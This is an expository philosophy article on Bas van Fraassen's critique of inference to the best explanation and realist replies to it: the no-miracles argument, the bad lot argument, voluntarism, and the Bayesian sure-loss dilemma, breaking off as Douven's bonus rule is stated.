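# Van Fraassen's critique of inference to the best explanation, and the replies to it

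## Inference to the best explanation and the argument from the success of science

Inference to the best explanation (IBE) means concluding that a hypothesis is true, or probably true, because it explains the evidence better than the available rivals do. Philosophers also call it abduction. Physicians seem to reason this way when they settle on the illness that best accounts for a patient's symptoms. Many philosophers of science think that scientists do the same when they come to believe in things nobody can see, such as electrons.

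The philosopher Bas van Fraassen is the best-known critic of inference to the best explanation. In *The Scientific Image* (1980) he argued that neither our ordinary habits of reasoning nor the success of science commits us to believing in unobservable things on the grounds that they would explain what we observe. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) he added that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot, and that a rule that gives good explanations extra credence (degree of belief) exposes anyone who follows it to sure losses.

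### What kind of inference it is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an example in which Tim and Harry have a row that ends their friendship, and someone then sees them jogging together. The best explanation that comes to mind is that they have made up, so one concludes that they are friends again. In general, one infers that a hypothesis is true because it would, if true, explain a fact that needs explaining, and no available rival would explain that fact as well.

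This inference is not deductive. In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. For example, if all As are Bs and this is an A, then this must be a B. The evidence about Tim and Harry does not guarantee that they are friends. They may be former business partners who still have money matters to discuss and decided to do so while exercising. Anyone who learns this will probably withdraw the original conclusion, even though the original evidence has not changed.

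IBE is not induction either, at least if induction means reasoning from observed frequencies alone. If 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, one may infer from the statistic alone that she speaks both. Nobody has such a statistic about former friends who go jogging together. The conclusion that Tim and Harry have reconciled rests instead on a judgement that reconciliation would explain the jogging better than the alternatives would. The difference lies in the reasoning, not the kind of data, so an inference from frequencies can also be IBE. For example, someone who has seen many grey elephants, and none of any other colour, may infer that all elephants are grey because that would best explain what they have seen.

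Philosophers usually say that simplicity, generality and fit with well-established theories make one explanation better than another, but they have no agreed account of any of these criteria or of how to weigh them against each other.

### Why realists need it

Van Fraassen formulates scientific realism as the view that science aims to give a literally true account of the world, and that accepting a scientific theory means believing it to be true. His alternative, constructive empiricism, holds that science aims only at empirically adequate theories, and that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate. A theory is empirically adequate when everything it says about observable things and events is true. This covers the past, present and future, including events that nobody will ever observe, so calling a theory empirically adequate already goes well beyond the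 evidence.

Van Fraassen calls something "observable" if, roughly, a person could perceive it with unaided senses when suitably placed. A mouse behind a wall is observable, and so is a distant planet, because a traveller who got close enough would see it. An electron is unobservable, and van Fraassen says the same of a cell under a microscope, since the viewer sees an image and people can disagree about what it shows.

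Van Fraassen reads scientific theories literally. A theory that mentions electrons makes a claim about electrons, not a coded claim about laboratory readings, and the claim is true or false. His constructive empiricism does not deny that electrons exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* emphasises, the view concerns what counts as success in science. A person who also believes in electrons adds a belief that science does not require, and need not be irrational in doing so.

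The realist therefore needs a reason to believe one theory over another when the two agree about everything observable but disagree about what is unobservable. The standard example is Einstein's special theory of relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's version of the ether theory, which make the same predictions although only Lorentz's includes an ether. No experiment can decide between them. Frequencies can't either, because calculating them requires an observed sample. Realists usually reply that special relativity is the better explanation, mainly because it posits less, and that this is a reason to believe it. The reply works only if explanatory merit is a guide to truth. In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), including van Fraassen, found that almost all the defences of realism then current relied on IBE.

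### The mouse in the wall

One argument for IBE is that everyone already reasons this way, so it would be arbitrary to refuse to do so about electrons. Van Fraassen gives the realist an everyday example. He hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet at midnight, and his cheese disappears. He infers "that a mouse has come to live with me", not merely that the signs of a mouse will continue.

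Van Fraassen replies that "people follow IBE" is itself a hypothesis about what people do, and that it has a competitor. People may believe that the best explanation is true, or they may believe only that it is empirically adequate. Both rules yield the same belief about a mouse, because a mouse is observable. If the mouse hypothesis is right about everything observable, then there is a mouse. However many examples of this kind the realist collects, they cannot show which rule people follow. They show that we infer things we have not observed, but not that we infer things we could not observe.

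Only a case about unobservables can distinguish between the rules, and realists and constructive empiricists interpret scientists' behaviour in such cases differently. When the physicist J. J. Thomson found that electric and magnetic forces deflected cathode rays just as they would deflect negatively charged bodies, he wrote that he could "see no escape from the conclusion" that the rays were charged particles. A realist takes this as a report of what Thomson believed, while a constructive empiricist can take it as a statement by someone working within a theory, who answers questions in its terms but leaves open whether all of it is true.

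Alan Musgrave argues in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* that the second rule is incoherent. He holds that to believe a hypothesis is to believe that it is true. To believe that it is empirically adequate is to believe something else, that the observable phenomena are as if it were true, and he thinks this explains nothing. Rain would explain a wet street, but the claim that everything looks as it would if rain were falling would not. So anyone who sets out to accept the best explanation, but accepts only its empirical adequacy, ends up with no explanation.

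Musgrave is right that such a person has not inferred an explanation, but the second rule does not require it. One can use explanatory merit to pick out a theory and then believe only part of what it implies, much as one might pick the most convincing witness and believe only what that witness reports having seen. Besides, van Fraassen needs the rule only as a rival description of our practice and does not recommend it. A realist might still say that the first rule is the simpler description, since people seldom ask whether a thing is observable before they infer it. That may well be so, but preferring a hypothesis about people because it is simpler is one of the kinds of reasoning in dispute.

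### Would success be a miracle?

The other argument van Fraassen attacks starts from the success of science. Theories predict eclipses, chemical reactions and the behaviour of semiconductors with great accuracy. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam said in 1975 that realism is the only philosophy that does not make this success a miracle. One would expect theories to succeed if they are at least approximately true, but their success is a mystery if they are false. This no-miracles argument is itself an IBE, with the success of science as the evidence and the truth of its theories as the explanation.

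Van Fraassen models his reply on Darwin. We can explain why the mouse runs from the cat without supposing that the mouse has grasped a truth about cats, because species that failed to cope with their natural enemies no longer exist. Scientists likewise put theories through fierce competition and discard the ones that fail, so "only the successful theories survive". A theory can survive by getting the observable regularities right, whether or not it is right about the unobservable ones.

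Realists have a good reply to this. Suppose a choir admits only singers with perfect pitch. The audition explains why everyone in the choir has perfect pitch, but not why a particular singer has it. Similarly, selection explains why the theories we hold are successful ones, but not why a particular theory, such as quantum mechanics, succeeds where others failed. Lyons (2003), in *Explaining the Success of a Scientific Theory*, attributes the point to Musgrave, Peter Lipton and Jarrett Leplin, and notes that van Fraassen had seen it first, in a footnote to the Darwinian passage.

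Defenders of the Darwinian answer accept the distinction and say they were answering only the first question. K. Brad Wray, who has developed the answer furthest, holds that it explains why we have successful theories at all. Van der Merwe (2023), in *Grounding the Selectionist Explanation for the Success of Science*, suggests that realists and their opponents may be talking past each other on this point. If so, van Fraassen has met Putnam's challenge as Putnam worded it, about the success of science in general, but a realist who asks why a particular theory succeeds needs a different answer.

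Musgrave's version of the argument concerns one theory at a time. Suppose that a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that all its predictions about observable things are true. The realist explains this by saying that the things the theory postulates exist and are as it describes them. The empiricist cannot explain it by saying that the theory is empirically adequate, because that is the fact to be explained. The empiricist could say instead that the world behaves as if the theory were true, but Musgrave regards this as the same claim in fancier words. The theory's truth is therefore the best available explanation. Musgrave adds the principle that it is reasonable to believe, tentatively, that the best available explanation of any fact is true, and concludes that it is reasonable to believe the theory.

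This argument is more careful than Putnam's, and it avoids the most common objection, which is the philosopher Larry Laudan's list of past theories that succeeded for a time but turned out to be false. Musgrave replies that these theories were only partly successful, and that partial truth can explain partial success. Ptolemy's astronomy put the earth motionless at the centre of the universe, yet it correctly predicted when the outer planets would seem to move backwards. It could do so because it correctly described the relative motions of the earth, the sun and those planets, as Copernicus's theory did.

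Lyons rejects Musgrave's starting point. He thinks the thing to be explained is the record of predictions confirmed so far. Empirical adequacy covers much more, including predictions nobody has checked, so citing it to explain that record is not circular. He also points out that a theory's truth does not by itself make success likely. Scientists must combine a theory with many auxiliary assumptions before they can predict anything, and a true theory with false auxiliaries may fail every test. He rejects both truth and empirical adequacy as general explanations of success, because theories that were neither true nor empirically adequate have made successful novel predictions. His examples include the caloric theory of heat, Newtonian mechanics and Bohr's 1913 model of the atom.

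Lyons does show that the two claims differ, but a claim can go beyond a fact without explaining it. Lipton, whom Lyons quotes, asked how the correctness of unchecked predictions could help to explain the correctness of the checked ones, and it is hard to see how it could. The empiricist does better to reject the demand for an explanation. Van Fraassen did so when Ian Hacking argued that it would be a gigantic coincidence if several unrelated kinds of microscope all showed the same structure when it was not there. He answered that Hacking had assumed, without saying so, that persistent similarities must have a true explanation. Someone who drops that assumption can believe that a theory is empirically adequate without seeking a further explanation.

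Musgrave makes two concessions that make the realist's conclusion easier to refuse. He grants that no evidence could favour the realist's explanation over the empiricist's alternative, since the two agree about everything observable, and he accepts that explanatory and evidential virtues sometimes diverge. He considers these concessions harmless because he thinks it can be reasonable to believe something without proof. But van Fraassen can agree that such a belief is reasonable in the sense of being permitted. Musgrave's conclusion contradicts him only if "reasonable" means that those who decline to believe are making a mistake.

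Lipton was a leading defender of IBE and sided with the realists about selection, but he did not think that the no-miracles argument added much. He gave his reasons in *Quests of a Realist* (2001), a review symposium on Stathis Psillos's *Scientific Realism* (1999) to which Redhead also contributed. Lipton wrote that the argument persuades only those who are already realists, since a constructive empiricist may reason from the same evidence to the same theory and infer only that it is empirically adequate. It also brings no new evidence. Someone who checks a barometer against the weather learns something new about the barometer, but a philosopher who points to a theory's successes is pointing to evidence that scientists have already counted in its favour.

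Psillos replied that the record of IBE is evidence. If the method has led to many successful theories, a new theory reached by the same method deserves more confidence than its own evidence would give it. This is a fair answer to the complaint about new evidence, but not to the complaint that the argument persuades only the converted. Both sides accept a record of successful predictions, but to count it as a record of reaching the truth about unobservables, one must already have settled the dispute.

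### Boyd's argument and the charge of circularity

Richard Boyd developed the most ambitious version of the argument in the 1980s. He wanted to explain the success of the methods that produce scientific theories, whereas Putnam wanted to explain the success of the theories themselves. Boyd also wanted his explanation to show that IBE is reliable.

1. Scientific methods depend on theories that scientists already accept. To shield an experiment from interference, for example, one needs a theory of what might interfere.
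2. These methods are reliable in practice: they keep producing theories that predict more and more accurately.
3. The best explanation of this reliability is that the background theories are at least approximately true.
4. So the background theories are at least approximately true.
5. Scientists arrived at most of those theories by IBE.
6. So IBE is a reliable form of inference.

Laudan and Arthur Fine objected that the argument is circular. The step from the third line to the fourth is an IBE, and the argument was supposed to establish that we may trust such steps.

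Psillos defends Boyd with a distinction he credits to Richard Braithwaite. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is among its premises, and such arguments are always worthless. An argument is rule-circular if it uses a rule of inference to reach a conclusion about that same rule. Boyd's argument is only rule-circular, and Psillos thinks this can be harmless as long as using the rule does not guarantee a favourable conclusion about it. Boyd's argument meets this condition, because the best explanation of the reliability of scientific method might have been something other than the truth of the background theories, and then IBE would not have supported a favourable conclusion about itself. Logicians similarly use deductive rules to prove that those same rules are sound.

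In the 2001 symposium, Igor Douven tested this defence with an absurd rule, inference to the worst explanation. Scientists who followed it would always infer the hypothesis that would explain the data worst, and their theories would presumably be very unsuccessful. To justify their method, they could start from the fact that their theories are unsuccessful and were all reached by inferring the worst explanation. The reliability of the method would be a terrible explanation of this failure, so by their rule the method is reliable. Like Boyd's argument, this one is rule-circular but not premise-circular. Douven modelled it on an older argument by Wesley Salmon against using induction to justify induction.

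Psillos can rule out the example because he also requires that one have no reason to doubt a rule one relies on in this way. The community has plenty of reason to doubt its rule, since its theories keep failing. This requirement belongs to externalism, a wider view in the theory of knowledge that a reliable method can justify a belief even if the believer cannot show that the method is reliable.

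This rescues Boyd's argument, but the argument then rests almost entirely on the new condition. Douven asks why one should accept that condition and whether IBE satisfies it. Everyone has at some time inferred the best explanation and been wrong, and Psillos gives no figure for how many such failures would amount to a reason for doubt. Van Fraassen meant his later arguments to supply more general reasons for doubt.

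Psillos also concedes that the argument is meant to reassure people who already trust IBE that their trust is coherent, not to convert anyone. This is a respectable aim, and perhaps no better defence is possible for a rule this basic. But it does not answer van Fraassen, who can grant that the realists' trust is coherent and deny only that this obliges him to share it.

Some realists have therefore tried to avoid the circularity by using plain induction. They argue that each discovery IBE leads to makes its reliability a little more probable, just as each new black raven supports the claim that all ravens are black. They often cite Neptune, which John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier proposed as the best explanation of irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and which astronomers found soon afterwards. But Neptune, like the mouse in the wall, is observable by van Fraassen's standard, so its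 discovery supports both the rule of inferring that the best explanation is true and the rule of inferring only that it is empirically adequate.

### Does van Fraassen rely on it himself?

Van Fraassen's positive reason for preferring constructive empiricism was that it "makes better sense of science" than realism does, without inflationary metaphysics, by which he meant such things as laws of nature and natural kinds. Mizrahi argues in *The “Positive Argument” for Constructive Empiricism and Inference to the Best Explanation* that this is an IBE, though van Fraassen doesn't call it one. On this reading, the evidence is that scientists theorise about unobservable things and test their theories by observation. Constructive empiricism is supposed to explain this better and more economically than realism does, and so is probably true. If van Fraassen distrusts that form of argument, he should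 distrust it here too.

Mizrahi considers two replies van Fraassen could make and rejects both. Van Fraassen might say that IBE is legitimate in philosophy but not in science. Mizrahi answers that the inference has the same structure in both, so the restriction looks like special pleading. Or van Fraassen might fall back on his voluntarism, the view that rationality permits any belief it does not forbid, and claim only that we may believe constructive empiricism. Mizrahi answers that constructive empiricism still involves an inference from what scientists visibly do to their beliefs, which nobody can observe. This second answer is weaker than the first. Van Fraassen did call sense-data (the private objects of perception that some philosophers postulated) theoretical entities of an armchair psychology, but it takes a further argument to put ordinary beliefs in the same class. Even if they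 belong there, voluntarism would still permit us to believe constructive empiricism.

A better defence is that van Fraassen rejected IBE only as a rule. In 1989 he wrote that someone who believes a thing because it is explanatory is "not thereby irrational", and becomes so only by making it a rule. Prasetya, in *Inference to the Best Explanation and van Fraassen’s Contextual Theory of Explanation*, uses this passage against Seungbae Park's similar charge that van Fraassen's theory of explanation rests on IBE. A bad form of argument can have good instances. For example, it is a fallacy to infer that a whole has some property because all its parts have it, but we can correctly infer that a wall made entirely of orange bricks is orange. In the same way, van Fraassen could reject IBE as a rule and accept a particular argument of that form, provided that something else supports it. He would still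 have to say what that support is.

Van Fraassen can reply to this, though he has to claim less. In *Constructive Empiricism Now*, he describes constructive empiricism as an answer to the question "what is science?". He has compared the task to interpreting a text. An interpretation has to fit what scientists do, and it succeeds if it makes their practice intelligible. *The Scientific Image* asked in particular how an empiricist could take part in science with a good conscience, and for that purpose constructive empiricism only has to fit the practice. He does not have to infer that it is true because it fits best. An empiricist will then value the interpretation's lack of metaphysics, but this is not evidence for it.

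Mizrahi would reply that making sense of something is explaining it. That may be true, but van Fraassen objected only to treating the quality of an explanation as a reason that obliges people to believe it. His argument is about how an empiricist can make sense of science, so it gives realists no reason to become empiricists. Those who see nothing wrong with laws of nature will not count it as an advantage that his account does without them.

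## The argument that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot

In *Laws and Symmetry*, van Fraassen argues that even if a true hypothesis usually gave a better explanation than its false rivals, this would not entitle us to believe the best explanation we have. The true hypothesis can be chosen only if somebody has thought of it, and perhaps nobody has. In that case, even people who judged explanations perfectly would pick the best of a bad lot, a set of hypotheses that are all false.

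The argument runs as follows.

1. People who use IBE choose among the hypotheses that someone has proposed. They cannot compare these with hypotheses nobody has thought of.
2. To believe a hypothesis is at least to consider it more likely to be true than false.
3. So anyone who believes the best hypothesis in a set must already think that the truth is more likely than not to be in that set.
4. Comparing the hypotheses in the set with one another gives no reason to think so.
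5. So the comparison alone cannot justify believing the winner.

Suppose a doctor knows of three diseases that would explain a patient's symptoms, and gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03. That leaves 0.60 for causes nobody has thought of. The first disease is more than four times as probable as its nearest rival, but there is still a 70 per cent chance that it is the wrong diagnosis. Suppose a more confident colleague leaves only 0.10 for unknown causes. If she agrees about how the three diseases compare, she gives the first one 0.675 and can reasonably believe that the patient has it. The doctors disagree only about how likely it is that the true explanation is among the three, and comparing the three cannot settle that.

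Van Fraassen objects to the step from "better than its rivals" to "probably true", which he calls the ampliative step because it goes beyond the evidence. His argument is the same however people judge explanations.

### Three replies van Fraassen expected

The most direct reply is to claim what van Fraassen calls privilege, a natural tendency to think of the right hypotheses. One might argue that evolution gave us this tendency. Van Fraassen answers that natural selection favours whatever worked in the past, which is no reason to expect our new theories to be true. The moths of industrial England, for example, turned dark because the light ones were easier prey, not because moths had begun to produce more dark offspring. This answer is more convincing for hypotheses about quarks than for hypotheses about mice. Guessing correctly what was rustling in the grass surely helped our ancestors survive,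 and mice still rustle in much the same way, so the guesses that worked then should still work now.

Alvin Plantinga suggested defending privilege on the religious ground that if God made us in his image, we can expect our guesses to be good. Van Fraassen replies that God might have enabled us to tell love from lust without giving us any talent for theorising about quarks. He concludes that belief in privilege is consistent but unsupported.

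Another reply, which van Fraassen calls *force majeure*, is that scientists have to work with some theory and must choose from those that exist. Van Fraassen agrees that circumstances may force us to act on the best option, but not that they can force us to think it a good one. He borrows William James's example of a walker in the mountains who must either jump a crevasse or spend the night exposed to the cold, and will almost certainly die either way. It can be reasonable for her to jump even if she expects to fall. Scientists can likewise stake their careers on a theory without believing it, because work on a false theory can still be worthwhile, as Newton's was.

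The last reply, which van Fraassen calls retrenchment, is to claim less for IBE. Perhaps the rule only ever told us to give the best explanation more credence, not to believe it outright, since explanatory power is a fallible sign of truth. Van Fraassen mainly answers that any rule for giving this extra credence leads to sure losses. He also has a more direct answer, known as the argument from indifference.

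### The argument from indifference

Van Fraassen thinks that for any theory we now consider best, many others, perhaps never formulated, fit the evidence so far and explain it at least as well. These theories disagree about what lies beyond the evidence, so most of them must be false. In his view, we know nothing relevant to the truth of our own theory except that it belongs to this class, so we should treat it as a random member, and therefore as very probably false. If our theory had 99 such rivals, and at most one of the hundred could be true, its probability would be no more than 0.01.

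This claim is much stronger than the bad lot argument, because it gives a reason to think that the truth is not in the lot. The bad lot argument needs only the absence of a reason to think that it is. Psillos objected that van Fraassen must first show that these rivals always exist. Ladyman and colleagues concede that van Fraassen "overplays his hand", but say that his conclusion needs only the possibility of equally good rivals, and that physics has some actual ones. For example, David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics makes the same predictions as the elementary standard version.

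The revised argument is not much better, because if the mere possibility of an equally good rival made it wrong to go beyond the evidence, nobody could justifiably infer anything from experience, not even that a theory will go on predicting correctly. The examples from physics avoid this problem, but Ladyman and colleagues acknowledge that physics may be unusual in having them. The bad lot argument doesn't depend on the revised argument or on these examples.

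### Does background knowledge narrow the field?

In a 1996 reply to the bad lot argument, Psillos argued that scientists always have well-supported background theories, which rule out most of the hypotheses that would otherwise fit the evidence. For example, when the French physicist Augustin Fresnel was deciding how light waves vibrate, he had only a few options to consider because he already accepted that light was a wave. He could then choose the option that needed the fewest ad hoc adjustments. If the background theories are approximately true, a short list of hypotheses that agree with them is likely to be a good one.

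Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, asks how we know that the background theories are true. Psillos says the evidence for them is overwhelming. But by his own account, scientists chose them from an earlier short list, which they drew up using still older theories. Van Fraassen can ask at each stage why anyone should think the list contained the truth. Background theories can also rule out good hypotheses. Einstein's proposal that light comes in quanta, for example, conflicted with the wave theory that had guided Fresnel.

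Psillos also argued that van Fraassen faces the same problem as the realist. The empirically adequate theory, like the true one, might be one nobody has thought of, so van Fraassen must assume some privilege too.

Ladyman and colleagues reply that there is no single empirically adequate theory. Only one of several competing theories can be true, but every theory that agrees with the true one about observable things is empirically adequate. A lot that contains the true theory therefore contains an empirically adequate one, but the reverse does not hold. Realists thus need a much stronger privilege than empiricists do, and empiricists who rely on background theories need only believe that these too are empirically adequate.

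This shows that empiricists assume less, but not that their assumptions have any support. Theories that fit everything observed so far can disagree about what we will observe tomorrow. If our best theory were a random pick from these theories, it would probably not be empirically adequate either, so the argument from indifference counts against van Fraassen's own beliefs about theories as well as the realist's. Ladyman and colleagues answer that if our theory is empirically adequate, so are all the rivals that fit the data equally well. But that is true only of rivals that agree with it on every observable fact, including those nobody has recorded yet.

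### What voluntarism permits

Ladyman and colleagues' more important answer is that Psillos mistook van Fraassen's target. Psillos thought that van Fraassen accepted IBE about observable things, such as the mouse in the wall, and rejected it only about unobservable ones. According to Ladyman and colleagues, van Fraassen used the mouse only to show that our everyday reasoning fits more than one description. His later arguments apply to IBE about anything. He rejects a rule that is objective, goes beyond the evidence and compels every rational person to believe its conclusions, but he does not reject the practice of inferring explanations.

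Psillos objected that he could not see the difference between a practice and a rule. The difference depends on van Fraassen's voluntarism. Van Fraassen borrows a contrast from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes between Prussian law, which forbids whatever it does not explicitly permit, and English law, which permits whatever it does not forbid. He prefers the English model of rationality to the Prussian one, on which we may believe only what reason compels us to believe.

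Van Fraassen uses the English model to answer the charge of scepticism. Psillos had argued that without IBE, van Fraassen could not justify even the belief that a theory is empirically adequate. On the English model, he does not have to justify it. Scientists may believe that a theory will keep predicting correctly, just as they may believe in electrons, because nothing forbids either belief.

This position requires van Fraassen to give up the idea that evidence justifies beliefs that go beyond it. Ladyman and colleagues say that he simply accepts the scepticism that follows from rejecting IBE in general. John Norton, a philosopher of science, argues that scepticism about all inductive inference underlay constructive empiricism from the start, though van Fraassen realised this only later. Realists such as Michael Devitt hold that our belief in ordinary objects, such as jets, also rests on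 their explaining what we perceive. Three of the 1997 reply's four authors thought that if this is right, it might be a serious problem for van Fraassen.

Voluntarism also makes it harder to criticise bad reasoning. Van Fraassen imagines a man who says he saw a flying saucer yesterday and therefore now believes in reincarnation. If the man has not contradicted himself, it is unclear what he has done wrong. Van Fraassen says we can still call him reckless or foolish, as we might if he had built a house badly or joined the wrong revolution. Van Fraassen admits that this is not a very satisfactory answer to the danger of relativism.

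Voluntarism also permits realists to believe that the truth is probably among the known hypotheses, and van Fraassen himself calls privilege consistent. So the bad lot argument shows only that people who do not share the realists' confidence are not making a mistake, not that realists are irrational.

### Lipton's two arguments

In 1993 Lipton tried to defend IBE without assuming privilege. He first proposed comparing a hypothesis with its negation. If we add to the known hypotheses the hypothesis that none of them is true, the enlarged set must contain the truth.

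Douven, who wrote the entry on abduction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answers that the extra hypothesis is too uninformative to compete. "Neither special relativity nor Lorentz's ether theory is true" makes no definite predictions, so it would rank very low as an explanation even if it were true. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, makes the same point with the example of a house where the lock is broken, the furniture is overturned and the valuables are missing. A break-in would explain all of this, while the claim that there was no break-in explains none of it. The break-in would win a comparison between the two, but any hypothesis that explained the scene would beat its own negation in the same way. In the medical example, "none of these three diseases" has a probability of 0.60, but the doctor could not have reached that figure by judging how well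 it explains the symptoms.

Lipton foresaw this difficulty and proposed an indirect comparison. If a more specific hypothesis entails that there was a break-in, and it ranks above "no break-in", then "break-in" must rank above "no break-in" too. Dellsén replies that the more specific hypothesis is only the original one with something added, such as the exact time of the break-in. If we cannot compare a break-in with no break-in, we cannot compare a break-in at three o'clock with no break-in either. Lipton's method can also find a rival that ranks above the original hypothesis, but then the original is no longer the best explanation, and the same worry arises about the rival.

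His second argument is that van Fraassen's position is unstable. Van Fraassen seems to grant that scientists are good at ranking the theories they have. But scientists rely on background theories to rank them, and if those were mostly false, the rankings would often be wrong. So most of the background theories must be at least approximately true. Scientists also arrived at these theories by thinking up hypotheses and ranking them, so they must be good at thinking up true ones.

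Dellsén finds an ambiguity in "good at ranking". It could mean that scientists rank theories by how well the evidence supports them. Van Fraassen can grant this without conceding that the background theories are true, because evidence can be misleading. It could also mean that scientists rank theories by how close they are to the truth. That would require mostly true background theories, but van Fraassen never granted that scientists rank theories this way, and it is not generally true that they do. For example, when Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents drift, the evidence arguably favoured fixed continents, and it did not favour drift until the 1950s or 1960s. Before then, geologists who followed the evidence ranked fixed continents above drift, even though drift was closer to the truth.

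Iranzo adds that scientists usually have only two or three serious candidates to rank, so they could often put the best one first by luck, with a chance of one in two or one in three. Lipton could reply that luck would not explain a long run of correct rankings. That is true, but to know that scientists have such a record, we would need to know which theories were closer to the truth. Realists and constructive empiricists disagree about whether we can know this when the theories differ only about unobservable things.

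### Is the rule at fault?

Schupbach (2013), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, argues that a lot with no true hypothesis is a bad input to IBE, and that the rule itself may still be sound. *Modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer q from p and "if p then q", can also lead to false conclusions from false premises, but nobody thinks this is a fault in the rule. We ask only whether it gives good results from good inputs, and Schupbach thinks we should judge IBE in the same way. He allows that van Fraassen may still have a case against the particular lots that realists consider.

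Dellsén answers that the premises of an IBE are the evidence and the claim that one hypothesis explains it better than the other available ones do. The hypotheses themselves are not premises, so the premises can be true when every hypothesis in the lot is false. Suppose you hear scratching in the wall and your cheese disappears, but you never think of a mouse. You consider only an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of these explanations, so you have reasoned from true premises to a very improbable conclusion, which cannot happen with *modus ponens*.

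Schupbach could insist that we judge IBE on the assumption that the lot contains a true hypothesis. Dellsén objects that this standard would approve of some terrible reasoning. Suppose a source has offered ten hypotheses and scientists have refuted nine of them. If we may assume that at least one of the ten is true, we should believe the tenth, even though the source was wrong about the other nine. Dellsén is right, and there is a simpler problem too. If people may use IBE only when the truth is in the lot, they need some reason to think it is, and van Fraassen's complaint was that they have none.

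### Repairing the rule

Many defenders of IBE have therefore changed the rule. Musgrave requires the best explanation to be satisfactory as well, and Lipton requires it to be good enough. Either requirement would stop us from believing in the prank. But neither philosopher has said what makes an explanation good enough, and we cannot find out by comparing it with its rivals. Iranzo accepts the consequence that justification depends on how good an explanation is in itself, and proposes criteria such as simplicity and the variety of the evidence it explains. On this view, the comparison that gave IBE its name contributes little to justification. Realists still have to show that an explanation that meets the criteria is probably true.

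Theo Kuipers weakens the conclusion instead. He says that if one hypothesis explains the evidence better than its rivals, we may infer only that it is closer to the truth than they are. This inference needs no privilege, because its premise and conclusion both only compare the available hypotheses. But the best hypothesis in a bad lot may still be far from the truth, so realists can no longer conclude that our best theories are even approximately true. The rule also assumes that better explanations are closer to the truth, which an empiricist need not grant.

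Dellsén would no longer use IBE to justify belief. He thinks its main use is to choose a working hypothesis for further research, which is close to what the American philosopher Charles Peirce meant by abduction. A bad lot is no objection to this use, since researchers can do no better than start from the best idea they have. Van Fraassen could accept the proposal without changing his views, since he had already said that scientists can bet on a theory without believing it.

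Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, tries to preserve the inference to belief in an explanation by strengthening its premises. In his example, an angry man finds the kitchen in a mess and at once blames the flatmate he has quarrelled with. It doesn't occur to him that his other flatmate is just as likely to have done it. His explanation is plausible and the best he has thought of, but he is not justified in believing it. Davey therefore requires a justified belief that the explanation is the best of all those *easily available*, including any that the man would think of if he calmed down, or could get by asking an expert or opening a textbook.

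Even this is not enough when the experts themselves know very little. Suppose that people have searched a strange forest for Bigfoot many times and found nothing. The best easily available explanation may be that Bigfoot does not exist. But if they know almost nothing about the forest, they may yet discover that some of its animals are extraordinarily good at hiding. So Davey also requires that we be justified in believing that the explanation would remain the best easily available one if inquiry continued freely, whatever new evidence and hypotheses turned up.

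This is a strong condition, but Davey thinks that scientists sometimes meet it, because a good test can rule out hypotheses that nobody has thought of. In an example he takes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, the physicist Jean Perrin wanted to know whether Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles suspended in a liquid, was caused by something outside the liquid. Perrin argued that any outside cause would make the particles move in a coordinated way. He found no coordination, so he could reject all such causes without listing them.

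This is the best answer to the bad lot argument so far, because it shows how evidence can reduce the probability of unconceived hypotheses. In the medical example, a test that ruled out every kind of infection would lower the 0.60 probability of unknown causes, even if most possible infections were unknown to medicine. But such a test works only against hypotheses that predict something different from what we observe. It cannot rule out an unconceived theory that agrees with ours about everything observable, so the constructive empiricist can accept Perrin's reasoning and still decline to believe our theory's claims about unobservable things.

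Davey's rule also gives up much of what made IBE attractive. People can use the rule only late in an inquiry, when they already know a lot about the subject. By then, as Davey acknowledges, the evidence that justifies their confidence in the explanation may justify believing it directly, so they would not need IBE.

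## The argument that rewarding explanations leads to sure losses

Retrenchment is the proposal that the best explanation earns only extra credence. Van Fraassen's main answer to it is a dilemma. A rule for giving this extra credence is redundant if it agrees with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences. If it departs from Bayes' rule, anyone who follows it will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

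### Bayes' rule

Credences run from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule says that when we learn some evidence E, our new credence in a hypothesis H should equal our old credence in H conditional on E:

new credence in H = P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, our credence in the hypothesis before we see the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. To find P(E), we multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and add up the results. Dividing by P(E) makes the new credences sum to 1.

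Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, illustrates the rule with an urn that holds either two violet balls and one green (H1) or one violet ball and two green (H2). Suppose we give each hypothesis a credence of 1/2 and then draw a violet ball. The likelihood of that draw is 2/3 under H1 and 1/3 under H2. Multiplying by the priors gives 1/3 and 1/6. Dividing each by their sum, 1/2, shows that our new credences should be 2/3 in H1 and 1/3 in H2.

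H1 is the better explanation of the violet ball, and Bayes' rule already favours it. Van Fraassen thinks everyday examples of IBE work the same way. He already thought it very probable that someone had eaten if there were dirty dishes, so he does not infer this when he sees them. Bayes' rule also lets people learn quickly. In another of his examples, a die may have any of ten biases, which give the ace a probability of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Someone who begins with equal credence in each bias gives the first toss a 0.55 probability of being an ace. The probability for the next toss rises to 0.87 after four aces in a row and to 0.955 after ten.

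IBE is unnecessary if it recommends only what Bayes' rule recommends. Samir Okasha and Lipton later argued that explanation can still help people follow Bayes' rule, but the betting argument is about rules that depart from that rule.

### A bonus for the best explanation

Van Fraassen only sketched such a rule, and Douven later made it precise. We multiply each hypothesis's likelihood by its prior, as before, but then add a bonus f(H, E) to the result for the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Finally, we rescale so that the credences sum to 1:

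new credence in H = [P(E | H) × P(H) + f(H, E)] / (the sum of the same expression over all the hypotheses)

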